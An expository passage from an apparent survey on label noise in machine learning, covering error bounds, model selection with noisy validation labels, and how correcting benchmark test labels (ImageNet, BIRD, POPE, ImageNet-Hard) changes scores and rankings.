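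The email filter that copied its labelling script treats every message with an unsubscribe link as spam. It matches all 40,000 of the script's labels, so L is zero. If it has memorised none of the 5,000 coin-flip labels, R is 50% and the bound is 7.5%. The filter actually misclassifies 10% of the mail. Adding more random examples would lower the bound further, because the filter agrees with the script on new messages. An attacker who poisoned the labels according to a learnable rule would benefit in the same way.

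Random errors in the labelled set are less harmful. The theorem then bounds the noisy error, and a developer who knows the noise rate can convert this into a bound on the clean error. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong at random and a model has learned the true rule without memorising anything. Then L is 10%, R is 50%, and the noisy error is at most 17.5%. Inverting the formula for noisy error gives (0.175 − 0.10)/0.80, so the clean error is at most about 9.4%.

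The unlabelled examples also need to resemble the labelled ones. If a company labelled last year's email and took its unlabelled examples from this year's, the half that randomly received correct labels would no longer be comparable with the labelled set, and the third step of the proof would fail.

### Measuring memorisation in noisy training sets

Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, developed a related measure for training sets that already contain wrong labels. It builds on their observation that accurate models are slow to memorise a new wrong label. An image network with 95.36% test accuracy needed 99 training steps to memorise the label "cat" for a picture of a deer, while a network of the same design, trained with 50% label noise, had 58.35% test accuracy and needed two steps.

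Their measure, called susceptibility, uses a small batch of examples with random labels. At regular intervals, a copy of the model takes one training step on this batch, and the developer records how far the copy's loss on the batch falls. The developer then discards the copy, so the random labels never affect the real model. Susceptibility is the average fall over training so far.

On CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise, susceptibility had a 0.88 correlation with the share of wrong training labels that the models had fitted. Training accuracy had a 0.61 correlation with clean test accuracy across all the models, and a 0.95 correlation after Forouzesh and colleagues removed the half with the highest susceptibility.

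They recommend choosing models with above-average training accuracy and below-average susceptibility. Neither figure is enough alone, since a model that gives every input the same label also has low susceptibility. On Clothing-1M, a million photographs labelled from their accompanying text, the models that met both conditions averaged 61.8% accuracy on a clean test set, while those with high training accuracy and high susceptibility averaged 57.9%.

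Unlike RATT, the measure does not bound a model's error. It ranks the models a developer has, and some poorly ranked models may be good. Forouzesh and colleagues found models that had memorised every wrong label in data with 10% label noise and still had high test accuracy. The measure is also likely to rank the faulty email filter above a perfect one, since the faulty filter matches more of its training labels without memorising individual messages.

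## Choosing a model with a noisy validation set

A developer whose labels contain errors usually holds back some of the labelled data and picks the model that agrees with those labels most often. *RATT* and susceptibility offer other ways to judge a model, but according to *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025), a noisy validation set is typically the only practical way to tune one, because a clean set would need manual labelling. Errors in the held-out labels matter for choosing a model only if they change which one ranks first.

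### Why the best model can still come first

Chen and colleagues, who distinguished the three kinds of accuracy, proved that under certain conditions the classifier with the highest noisy accuracy also has the highest clean accuracy. Write Tᵢⱼ for the probability that an example of true class i has the recorded label j. The theorem assumes that:

- the noise is class-conditional, so these probabilities are the same for every example of a class;
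- the true label is more common within each class than any particular wrong one (Tᵢᵢ is greater than every other Tᵢⱼ);
- at least one of the classifiers under consideration is right about every example.

When an example's true class is i, a classifier that predicts i matches the recorded label with probability Tᵢᵢ, while one that predicts j matches it with a lower probability, Tᵢⱼ. Every kind of mistake therefore reduces noisy accuracy. Only a perfect classifier reaches the highest possible value, which is the share of correct labels, 1 − η.

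The proof also gives a limit on clean error. Let d be the smallest difference between Tᵢᵢ and any other Tᵢⱼ, which is the least that a mistake can cost. Then

clean error ≤ (1 − η − noisy accuracy) / d

With two classes and 30% random noise, the maximum noisy accuracy is 70% and d is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A model that scores 66% is 4 points short of the maximum, so its clean error is at most 4/0.4 = 10%. Here every mistake lowers noisy accuracy by the same amount, so the clean error is exactly 10% and the clean accuracy is 90%. The earlier formula for noisy accuracy gives the same result.

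These results assume an unlimited supply of noisy examples. For a validation set of n examples, Chen and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the underlying noisy accuracy is no more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) below the measured one. This margin is the 4.8 points given earlier for 1,000 examples and 99% confidence. Converting to clean accuracy means dividing by 0.4, which turns 4.8 points into 12, so the model that scored 66% is only guaranteed a clean accuracy of 78%, although Chen and colleagues call the bound very tight. With 10,000 examples, the guarantee rises to 86%. As with RATT's bound, picking the best of 100 candidates means dividing δ by 100, which increases the margin in noisy accuracy for 1,000 examples from 4.8 to 6.8 points.

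### Early stopping on noisy accuracy

Chen and colleagues tested this method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They corrupted the training labels, held back 5,000 of the 50,000 images for validation, and trained a large network for 200 epochs (passes through the training data). They compared the network's clean test accuracy after the last epoch with its clean test accuracy after the epoch when it was most accurate on the noisy validation labels.

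| Dataset | Noise | Last epoch | Epoch chosen on noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40%, random | 74.2 | 90.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60%, random | 59.2 | 82.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% of five classes, into a similar class | 79.5 | 89.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40%, random | 56.0 | 66.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40%, each class into the next | 51.1 | 54.5 |

They also tested three training methods designed to resist noise. On CIFAR-10, two of them gained less than ordinary training because their accuracy fell less by the end of training. Co-teaching, in which two networks select low-loss examples for each other, went from 92.2% to 92.4% with 40% random noise. The third method, DMI, went from 41.6% to 91.1% at the same noise level because its accuracy had collapsed by the last epoch in at least some of the runs.

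The table compares choosing a model on noisy labels with not choosing one. Chen and colleagues compared noisy labels with clean ones, using the Clothing-1M photographs, whose label errors are real. Ordinary training reached 69.0% when they chose the epoch on 14,000 clean labels and 69.1% when they chose it on 14,000 noisy ones. But training lasted only ten epochs, and in both cases the chosen epoch was about one percentage point better than the last, so the choice of epoch mattered little.

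Toner and Storkey provide better evidence. They stopped training once noisy validation accuracy had not improved for ten epochs and went back to the best epoch, then repeated the procedure with clean validation labels. In 93% of the 60 combinations of ten noisy datasets and six loss functions, noisy validation labels did at least as well as clean ones, or the margins of error overlapped. On MNIST with random noise and the standard loss function, accuracy was 34.2% without early stopping, 88.4% with noisy validation labels and 88.3% with clean ones.

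The 93% is a generous count, because when results vary widely between runs, the margin of error is wide enough for even a large gap to count as a match. On a set of handwritten characters with input-dependent noise, one loss function averaged 53.9% with noisy stopping and 75.1% with clean stopping. These count as a match because the three runs with noisy stopping had a standard deviation of 27.9 points. The overall result is still impressive, since noisy stopping was ahead of clean stopping or less than a point behind it in 49 of the 60 combinations.

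Early stopping itself causes some of the remaining trouble. On CIFAR-10 with label errors between similar classes, training to the end beat both versions of early stopping for all six loss functions. Its lead over noisy stopping was up to 5 points for the five most common losses and 10 points for the sixth. Waiting ten epochs for an improvement was probably not long enough. Toner and Storkey warn that clean accuracy sometimes rises a second time late in training, particularly when there is little noise.

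### Tuning other settings

Developers also use validation sets to choose settings such as the learning rate. In *crowd-hpo*, Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works with real human labelling errors. They made seven versions of each of five collections, labelled mostly by crowdworkers, by keeping different subsets of the labels. After a majority vote among the remaining labels, between 11% and 87% of the resulting labels were wrong, depending on the version. For each of 13 training methods, they tried 50 combinations of settings and used each of several criteria to pick one, with and without access to the true labels.

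Choosing models with true labels gave the best average rank, as expected, but criteria that used only noisy labels did nearly as well. The methods' default settings consistently did badly. Most of the versions have more than one label per example, so some of the label errors cancel out. Choosing with noisy labels would probably work less well for a developer who has only one label per example.

Some evidence points in the other direction. *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023) compared methods on several very noisy datasets, and most methods did better when clean validation labels determined both the settings and the stopping point.

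### Comparing imperfect models

Chen and colleagues' theorem identifies a perfect classifier, but developers have to choose among imperfect ones. Suppose annotators record 40% of dogs as cats and make no other mistakes. Model A calls 20% of dogs cats, and model B calls 10% of dogs fish. Both are right about everything else. On dogs, A matches the recorded label 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) and B 54% of the time (0.9 × 0.6). A therefore has higher noisy accuracy despite making twice as many mistakes, because its mistakes match the recorded label 40% of the time and B's never do.

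This noise satisfies the first two assumptions of the theorem but not the third, because neither model is perfect. Toner and Storkey proved that noisy accuracy picks the best model from every possible set if and only if the noise is random and its rate is low enough for the true label to remain the most common. In their experiment with 42% of labels moved to one particular wrong class, choosing a decision tree's depth by noisy accuracy gave a tree 18 points less accurate than the best one.

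A neural network trained on the same data didn't have this problem. Its accuracy on noisy and clean labels peaked at almost the same epoch. Toner and Storkey admit that their theory doesn't explain this. One plausible reason is that successive epochs of one run produce similar models, which get worse on both measures as they memorise wrong labels. If so, a noisy validation set is safer for deciding when to stop training than for comparing a tree with a network.

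### Errors that depend on the input

Annotators and models often find the same cases hard, which breaks the theorem's first assumption. In the following two-class example, half of the inputs are clear and correctly labeled, and the other half are hard, with 40% of their labels wrong.

| Model | Accuracy on clear inputs | Accuracy on hard inputs | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
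| C | 100 | 70 | 85 | 77.0 |
| D | 92 | 92 | 92 | 75.2 |

Model D is 7 points more accurate but has the lower score. A mistake on a clear input always counts against a model, whereas on a hard input the recorded label is wrong so often that a mistake costs only 0.2 of a match on average. Toner and Storkey express this as an extra term in the formula for noisy error. For two classes,

noisy error = η + clean error × (1 − 2η) + 2 × covariance

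where the covariance is between the model's accuracy on an input and the noise rate there. It is −0.03 for model C, which is least accurate where the labels are worst, and 0 for model D. If the covariance is zero for every candidate, the ranking is correct.

*Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) reports on two image classifiers trained on ten classes with 40% input-dependent label noise. One had an accuracy of 46.5% on the noisy labels and 65.8% on the clean ones. The other, trained by co-teaching, had 45.9% and 69.9%, so a developer with only the noisy labels would have picked the model that was 4 points worse. If the label errors had been independent of the models' mistakes, the noisy accuracies would have been about 41% and 43%, and the better model would have scored higher. Mistakes that coincided with label errors raised the noisy accuracy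 of both models, but raised the worse model's more.

The email filter that copied its labelling script is the extreme case. If 60% of the company's mail is legitimate, the script mislabels one legitimate message in six, so the true label is still by far the most common in each class. But the recorded label is always wrong for newsletters, which a table of error rates by class would not show.

Herde and colleagues describe one 2017 remedy for such errors. The developer adds artificial label errors to the training set, based on an estimate of the real noise, and leaves the validation labels unchanged. Models that pick up false patterns from the training labels then score worse. The remedy depends on that estimate, which is hard to make for errors that nobody has noticed.

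### Small differences between models

Even when label noise is random, a validation set may be too small to show which of two good models is better. For example, two models might have clean accuracies of 90% and 89% and give different answers on 5% of examples. On 1,000 correctly labelled examples, the better model scores higher about 92% of the time. With 30% of the labels wrong, that falls to about 71%.

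When two models disagree on an example with two possible classes, exactly one of them matches the recorded label. Label noise at rate η therefore leaves the random variation in their accuracy difference almost unchanged, but it multiplies the expected difference by 1 − 2η. To be as sure of the choice as with clean labels, a developer needs 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples, which is about 6 times as many at 30% noise and 25 times at 40%.

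Holding back so many examples may leave too few for training. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* proposes *Label Wave*, a method for choosing when to stop training without a validation set. It counts the training examples whose predicted class changes from one epoch to the next, smooths the count, and stops at its first low point. The developer still has to choose how much to smooth the count and how long to wait before accepting a low point. Baygorrea and Gomes tried nine combinations of these settings alongside other stopping rules and ranked them all using clean labels. They acknowledge that this gives the winner help that a developer wouldn't have.

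### Best, last and validation-selected accuracy

Researchers who corrupt labels themselves still have the clean ones, and many use them to choose models. Chen and colleagues note that many experiments on CIFAR-10 tuned their settings on its 10,000 clean test images. Herde and colleagues list 15 earlier studies of learning from crowdworkers' labels and find none that systematically tuned on noisy labels. Other researchers copy settings from earlier papers. *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) criticises this practice because the best settings depend on the network and the rest of the training recipe.

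Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, distinguish three figures that a paper can report for a training run:

- B is the best test accuracy at any epoch.
- L is the average test accuracy over the last few epochs.
- V is the test accuracy at the epoch with the highest accuracy on a noisy validation set.

The choice of epoch can decide whether a model looks robust. In Baygorrea and Gomes's experiments on handwritten digits, the network's best accuracy in any epoch was 98.6% with clean labels and 94.8% with 60% of the labels wrong, a loss of under 4 points. After the last epoch, the same runs had accuracies of 98.5% and 43.0%, a loss of more than 55 points.

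Ma and colleagues object to B and L because both need a clean test set, which users generally lack. This objection is decisive against B, since nobody can find the best epoch without clean labels. L needs clean labels only to measure the result, since anyone can train for a fixed number of epochs. But L penalises methods that would have done well with early stopping.

Their benchmark covers ordinary training and ten methods for noisy labels, on seven medical image datasets, with three runs of each experiment. Three of the datasets have real label errors. In DRTiD, a set of retina photographs, the noisy labels come from community health workers and the clean ones from expert consensus. Kaggle DR+ is a larger set of retina photographs, and CheXpert consists of chest X-rays with labels that software extracted from radiologists' reports. Averaged over ordinary training and the ten methods, the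 results are:

| Dataset | B | V | L | B − V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRTiD | 53.1 | 48.6 | 45.0 | 4.5 |
| Kaggle DR+ | 62.3 | 60.6 | 58.9 | 1.7 |
| CheXpert | 39.2 | 34.9 | 32.3 | 4.3 |

Choosing the epoch on test data therefore adds about 2 to 5 points on average, and nearly 12 in the worst case. On average, choosing it on noisy labels was better than training to the end, but it was worse in 13 of the 33 combinations of method and dataset, by up to 2.8 points.

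The rankings also change with the measure. On DRTiD, ordinary training ranks above all ten special methods on B and V, but below four of them on L. On CheXpert, VolMinNet, which estimates how often annotators confuse each pair of classes, ranks seventh on B, ninth on L and first on V. Ma and colleagues nevertheless base their overall ranking on L.

With artificial noise, the results mostly agree with the theory. On PathMNIST, which has images of tissue in nine classes, ordinary training with 50% random noise has a B of 93.8%, a V of 93.0% and an L of 52.3%. At 90% noise, noisy selection fails, and nine of the eleven training methods have a V below the 11% expected from guessing. By Ma and colleagues' formula, each wrong label is then slightly more common than the true one (11.25% against 10%), so models that avoid the right answer score higher on the validation set. B partly hides this failure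 because it comes from the luckiest epoch. One method has a B of 24.5% but a V of 2.3%.

The tables also contain some mistakes. B is the maximum over all epochs, so V cannot exceed it, but it does in at least six places, including one where V is 90.5% and B is 85.0%. A difference of a point or two between methods in these tables is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

Wrong validation labels explain only part of the gap between B and V. B is the highest of many scores on the same images that determine the final result, so it would be too high even if the validation labels were perfect. Small validation sets also lower V. DRTiD has only 400 validation images, on which an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points. Choosing the epoch on a separate clean validation set would isolate the effect of the wrong labels. Toner and Storkey did this and found that wrong validation labels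 usually lowered accuracy by less than a point, though their noise was artificial. Ma and colleagues' figures don't show how much accuracy is lost with real medical label errors.

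## What correcting test labels did to scores and rankings

Developers compare their models on public test sets called benchmarks, and many people choose a model by its rank. Wrong labels in a test set can put the wrong model first. Researchers have corrected the labels of well-known benchmarks and scored the same models again to find out how often this happens.

Wrong labels can move a score in either direction:

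measured accuracy = true accuracy − correct answers marked wrong + wrong answers credited

Each term is a share of all test examples. The worse of two models ranks higher if the last two terms favour it by more than the difference in true accuracy.

### Ten test sets checked by crowdworkers

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for errors in ten widely used test sets. They used confident learning to flag suspect labels, then showed each flagged example to five crowdworkers. The workers saw the recorded label and the label a model preferred, and said whether the example matched the first, the second, both or neither. A recorded label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers endorsed it. About half of the flagged labels were wrong by this standard.

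| Test set | Content | Labels found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 0.54% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Forum posts | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs, 256 classes | 1.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.83% |
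| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | Doodles | 10.12% |

On average, 3.3% of the labels in the test sets were counted as wrong. Some of these errors are doubtful, because a label was also counted as wrong if the workers couldn't agree on any answer. That happened with 552 of the 725 IMDB reviews counted as mislabeled.

Experts reviewed a sample of ImageNet images that confident learning had not flagged and found a problem with 16% of the labels. Northcutt and colleagues therefore estimated that about 20% of all ImageNet labels are wrong. In more than half of the cases that confident learning missed, the image showed both the recorded class and another one. If such images count as correctly labelled, the same review implies an error rate of about 9%.

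### ResNet-18 against larger networks

Northcutt and colleagues then scored 34 published networks on ImageNet. Correcting the labels left the overall ranking largely unchanged, but the results were very different on the 1,428 images for which most workers had agreed on a new label. The table shows how often each of four networks matched the original label and the new one on those images.

| Network | Matches original label | Matches corrected label | Matches neither |
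|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 6.5 | 82.4 | 11.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 13.5 | 73.7 | 12.7 |
| NASNet-large | 19.6 | 66.3 | 14.1 |
| AlexNet | 11.1 | 59.0 | 30.0 |

ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are versions of the same design with 18 and 50 layers, and NASNet-large is larger than both. On the images whose labels were corrected, NASNet-large ranks first of 34 models by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while ResNet-18 moves from last to first.

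A larger network could gain from wrong labels because it can learn finer patterns, including patterns in the annotators' mistakes. Suppose annotators label most ferrets correctly but call dark ones "mink". A small network might learn only what ferrets look like in general and call the dark ones ferrets too. A larger one might also learn the exception and be scored as correct on every dark ferret in the test set. Developers could strengthen this effect by choosing designs and settings that score well on the original validation labels. Northcutt and colleagues suggest both explanations but tested neither. Size can't be the whole explanation, because AlexNet and two other weak networks come last on the corrected labels.

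The 1,428 mislabelled images are 2.9% of those with a settled label. Correcting them raises every network's accuracy, by 1.4 points for NASNet-large and 2.2 for ResNet-18, but these gains are too small to reverse a large lead. To simulate a noisier test set, Northcutt and colleagues randomly removed correctly labelled images, which raised the share of mislabelled ones. They report that ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50 on corrected labels when that share reaches 9%.

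The 9% figure looks too low. ResNet-18 leads by 8.7 points on the mislabelled images, so for the two to tie at 9%, ResNet-50 would have to lead by only 0.9 points on the rest. But PyTorch, the software library that supplies both networks, lists their ImageNet accuracies as 69.8% and 76.1%. If ResNet-50 led by about 6 points on the correctly labelled images, they would tie at around 40%. The paper also lists a second ResNet-50, from another library, which does worse on the corrected labels, but even that one would have to lead by only 1.5 points for a tie at 9%.

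The choice of images may also favour networks that make predictions similar to those of the ResNet-50 used to select them. That model flagged the suspect labels, so the set leaves out wrong labels that it had learned to reproduce, and each corrected label is the class it predicted.

### Database questions with wrong answers

Text-to-SQL systems turn plain-language questions into queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. A benchmark supplies questions and reference queries, and a system gets credit if its query returns the same result as the reference. Annotators need to know both SQL and the subject to write the reference queries, and they often get them wrong.

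*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) audited two text-to-SQL benchmarks. An AI agent tested each reference query against its database, and SQL experts checked every problem it reported and looked for similar ones elsewhere. They found errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) in a subset of BIRD and in 76 of 121 (62.8%) in Spider 2.0-Snow. One Spider query swapped longitude and latitude. Some BIRD annotators took "K-12" to mean grades 1 to 12, leaving out kindergarten.

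Jin and Zhu drew 100 examples at random from BIRD's development set, corrected 48 of them, and ran 16 publicly available systems on both versions. On average, 16.4 of a system's answers changed from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong, a net gain of 8.4 points. Scores rose for twelve systems and fell for four.

CHESS gained the most, rising from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first. For 12 of the questions it gained, only the reference query had changed. In 11 of these, CHESS's original answer already matched the new reference, so a correct answer had been marked wrong. In five of the 12, the annotators had forgotten the keyword DISTINCT, which stops a query from counting the same item twice.

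SFT CodeS-15B's score fell from 56% to 52%. Three of the answers it lost had been wrongly credited, since only the reference query was corrected. In two of those, the system had omitted DISTINCT, just as the annotators had. It lost ten more on examples where the question or its background notes had also changed. These are harder to interpret because the system may have answered the old question correctly and failed the new one.

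Correcting the labels changed the ranking of the 16 systems a great deal. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.32 between the rankings on the original and corrected labels. The 100 examples were a fairly typical sample, since the ranking on their original labels had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set. But 16 systems are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, and a rough 95% interval for the 0.32 runs from −0.2 to 0.7. An accuracy near 70% on 100 questions also has a standard error of 4.6 points, so some changes in rank between systems with similar scores could be due to chance.

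### Objects that were not in the picture

POPE tests whether models that take both images and text report objects that aren't there. It asks six questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" about each of 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection with labels for 80 kinds of object. The recorded answer is "yes" for three questions and "no" for the other three. The test has three versions, which share the "yes" questions but differ in how they pick the objects for the "no" questions.

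For Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, two people checked all the photographs and agreed on new answers. Among the "yes" questions, 9.3% had the wrong answer and 13.8% were ambiguous, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. Among the "no" questions, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% ambiguous. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong answers, dropped the ambiguous questions and scored 17 models again. POPE's main metric is F1, which combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects it finds:

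F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of objects correctly reported, FP the number reported but absent, and FN the number missed. The table shows results for four of the models, averaged over the three versions.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, corrected | F1 rank, original | F1 rank, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 89.5 | 91.6 | 1 | 10 |
| Ovis2-4B | 90.3 | 94.8 | 3 | 1 |
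| InternVL2.5-78B | 89.4 | 94.9 | 12 | 2 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 88.5 | 94.1 | 14 | 4 |

Accuracy rose for all 17 models, by 0.6 to 5.6 points. The biggest gains went to models that answered "yes" less often. InternVL2.5-78B answered "yes" to 44% of the original questions and InternVL2.5-26B to 54%. When the labels listed an object that wasn't in the photograph, these models were more likely to say "no", and the benchmark counted that as a miss. After the corrections, the 78B model's misses fell from 254 to 78 and the 26B model's from 98 to 12.

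Spearman's correlation between the original and corrected F1 rankings, calculated from the 17 published positions, is 0.00, so a model's original rank would not have helped a developer predict its corrected rank. Because the original F1 scores were all within 4.4 points of each other, gains that differed by 5 points or more could reorder the models completely.

The wrong labels made InternVL2.5-26B look less accurate than it was, but also less prone to inventing objects, which is the fault POPE is supposed to detect. In the version with randomly chosen absent objects, the model gave false reports on 60 of 1,500 "no" questions (4.0%) under the original labels and 111 of 1,615 (6.9%) after correction. Most of the extra false reports were of objects that the annotators had also wrongly marked as present.

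### Images that every classifier gets wrong

When models do too well on a benchmark, researchers often build a harder one from the examples that models still get wrong. The new benchmark then includes mislabelled examples as well as difficult ones, because a model that answers a mislabelled example correctly is marked wrong.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on ImageNet's validation images using ReImageNet, a recent relabelling by people. By that standard, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Of the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the test got wrong, 61% of those with a settled label were mislabelled. The two figures are related by

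share wrong among images kept = π × c / f

where π is the share of wrong labels in the whole collection, c is the share of mislabelled images that the filter keeps, and f is the share of all images that it keeps. The filter kept about 21% of the mislabelled images and under 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

ImageNet-Hard is a published benchmark made this way. It has 10,980 images that CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, misclassified in each of 324 differently zoomed crops. About half of the images come from ImageNet, and for 32% of those, every answer the benchmark accepts is wrong.

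Guo corrected the labels of 598 sampled ImageNet-Hard images and reports that the accuracy of the best of 103 models rose by 10.5 points. Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, acted as judges, and any class they both named became an additional accepted answer. The original label stayed valid even if it was wrong, so the correction could raise a model's score but not lower it.

Guo got a very different result on the images from ImageNet with strict scoring, which accepted only the classes that ReImageNet's annotators had found in each picture and left out pictures that contained no ImageNet class. The best model's accuracy went from 64.3% to 65.3%, and the 95% interval for the change, −0.2 to 2.2 points, includes zero. The original accuracy was nearly right because two large errors in it almost cancelled. Under strict scoring, 26% of the answers previously marked wrong became correct,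 adding about 9 points, and 13% of those previously marked correct became wrong, removing about 8.

Rankings changed little under either method. Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.90 for the lenient scores on the sample and 0.93 for the strict ones. A τ of 0.90 means that roughly one pair in 20 changed order, or about 260 of the pairs among 103 models. Under strict scoring, no model in the top ten moved more than two places.

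Correcting labels can change the conclusion about a group of models even when the ranking stays similar. Researchers sometimes ask whether a model does better on a hard benchmark than its ordinary ImageNet accuracy would predict. On ImageNet-Hard, 22 models of CLIP's type did on average 3.7 points worse than predicted with the original labels, but 2.1 points better with the lenient corrections. This result depends heavily on the AI judges, which missed many wrong labels and chose from options partly proposed by a model of CLIP's type. On the half with human corrections, the models still did worse than predicted, though the average gap shrank from 12.5 to 8.4 points.

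Not every benchmark of this kind has the problem. ImageNet-A also consists of images that a classifier got wrong, but people then selected clear pictures of single objects. One annotator working for Guo judged 10% of the labels in a sample to be wrong, about the same share as in ImageNet itself.

### Why shared errors partly cancel

A wrong label can change the difference between two models' scores only if the models answer that question differently, because otherwise it affects both scores equally. Apart from chance variation, random label errors only shrink the difference, as the formula for noisy accuracy implies.

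*BigO(Bench)* (Chambon, Roziere and colleagues, 2025) offers a realistic case. It tests whether language models can tell how a program's running time grows with input size. For example, doubling the input might double the time or quadruple it. Software produces the reference answers by running each program on increasingly large inputs and fitting a curve to the times. These answers matched a person's for 84% of the 125 programs checked.

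Suppose the other 16% are all wrong labels, spread evenly and at random over the 11 classes of running time in the test. By that formula, a model that is right 60% of the time scores 51.0%, and one that is right 50% of the time scores 42.8%. Both scores are at least 7 points too low, but the gap between them shrinks only from 10 points to 8.2.

The errors don't cancel out, however many models take the test, if they always favour the same way of answering. For example, some sorting programs are usually fast but very slow on certain inputs, and the correct answer describes the slow case. Chambon and colleagues acknowledge that their software may fail to find the worst inputs, which would make the reference answer too optimistic. A model that correctly gives the worst case would then score lower than one that gives the usual case.

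In the benchmark's second task, models write programs with a required running time. The software measures each model's own program, so the measurement errors can differ between models on the same problem, and less of the error cancels when the models are compared.

Label errors still distort the scores, even if they cancel out when models are compared. One of the benchmark's metrics gives credit for a problem only if a model is right about every program selected for it, typically two. If 84% of the reference answers are right and the errors are independent, even a perfect model would score about 0.84², or 71%. The best reported score is 41.4%, so label errors can't explain most of the failures.

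A developer who only wants to know which of two models is more accurate can check just the labels of the test examples on which the models disagree. If they disagree on 5% of 10,000 examples, correcting those 500 labels gives the same difference in accuracy as correcting all 10,000.

### Scores too low, scores too high and unsafe rankings

| Benchmark | Models | Labels corrected | Change in accuracy | Agreement between rankings |
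|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 34 | 2.9% | +1.4 to +2.2 points | Largely unchanged |
| BIRD, 100 examples | 16 | 48%, including changed questions | −7% to +31% of the original score | Spearman 0.32 |
| POPE | 17 | 9.3% of "yes", 1.7% of "no", ambiguous ones dropped | +0.6 to +5.6 points | Spearman 0.00, by F1 |
| ImageNet-Hard, ImageNet half, strict | 103 | 32% had no correct label | +1.0 point for the best model | Kendall 0.93 |

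Wrong test labels usually made benchmark accuracy too low. Accuracy rose after correction for every network on ImageNet, every model on POPE and three quarters of the text-to-SQL systems, because these models gave the correct answer to mislabelled examples more often than they repeated the error.

The original test labels overstated the accuracy of four text-to-SQL systems. Correcting the labels moved two of them, Contextual-SQL and OpenSearch-SQL, from first and second place to seventh and eleventh. The top systems in any ranking may be overrated in this way, because a system can get there by being accurate, by being lucky or by sharing the annotators' mistakes.

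The share of wrong labels was a poor predictor of how much correcting them would change the ranking. On POPE, fewer than 6% of the labels were clearly wrong, yet the corrected ranking had no relation to the original. Nearly a third of the ImageNet images in ImageNet-Hard had no correct label, but the ranking hardly changed, probably in part because the 103 models differed much more in ability than those tested on POPE.

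Label errors can also badly distort a system's rank even when they barely affect its score. The score of the text-to-SQL system GSR rose by only 3% in relative terms after the corrections, but GSR fell from fourth place to thirteenth because most of its competitors improved much more.

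## Random, biased and deliberately chosen label errors

Unlike wrong test labels, which distort a model's score, wrong training labels change the model itself, and how much depends on which examples are mislabeled. Good classifiers tolerate many random errors. Far fewer errors can do as much damage if they are all in one group of people, and an attacker who chooses the labels may need only a couple of dozen wrong ones to change a prediction.

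*Fault Lines*, the benchmark by Jackson and colleagues, allows a direct comparison of random and biased errors. It tests 22 classifiers on 15 two-class datasets that range from 2,220 to about four million rows.

### Random errors in tables of data

Jackson and colleagues randomly flipped between 0 and 50% of the training labels. The table gives average results for six of the models. CatBoost and Robust-GBDT are boosted-tree models, which build decision trees one after another, each correcting the mistakes of the earlier ones. Robust-GBDT also uses a loss function meant for noisy labels. FT Transformer is a transformer that treats each column of a table somewhat like a word. ResNet and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) are simpler neural networks.

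AUC is again the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Accuracy, 0% | Accuracy, 10–20% | Accuracy, 30–40% | AUC, 0% | AUC, 10–20% | AUC, 30–40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-GBDT | 85.35 | 84.91 | 84.26 | 82.96 | 81.38 | 78.97 |
| CatBoost | 85.06 | 84.88 | 83.61 | 83.95 | 81.92 | 78.77 |
| FT Transformer | 85.05 | 85.02 | 84.01 | 82.44 | 81.08 | 80.98 |
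| ResNet | 83.77 | 83.41 | 81.98 | 80.95 | 80.02 | 76.93 |
| MLP | 83.24 | 83.04 | 82.16 | 78.16 | 76.64 | 73.94 |
| SVM | 83.43 | 81.15 | 78.11 | 78.26 | 76.39 | 71.83 |

At 30–40% noise, CatBoost loses 1.5 points of accuracy but 5.2 points of AUC. Its RLA is 0.017, and the same formula applied to AUC gives 0.062.

FT Transformer appears to hold up best, but its averages leave out two datasets that have too many columns for it. Those two are probably hard, since CatBoost's accuracy fell most on datasets with many columns (a correlation of −0.75 across the 15 datasets). Leaving them out may therefore account for part of the transformer's apparent advantage.

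Jackson and colleagues report that random noise of up to 40% caused no statistically significant degradation. This is weak evidence of robustness, because even an average difference of 5.9 points was not significant by their own figures. The test seems to have compared accuracies pooled across very different datasets, and differences between datasets can hide the effect of noise. Comparing each model with itself on the same dataset would have been more sensitive.

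### How rare classes hide the damage

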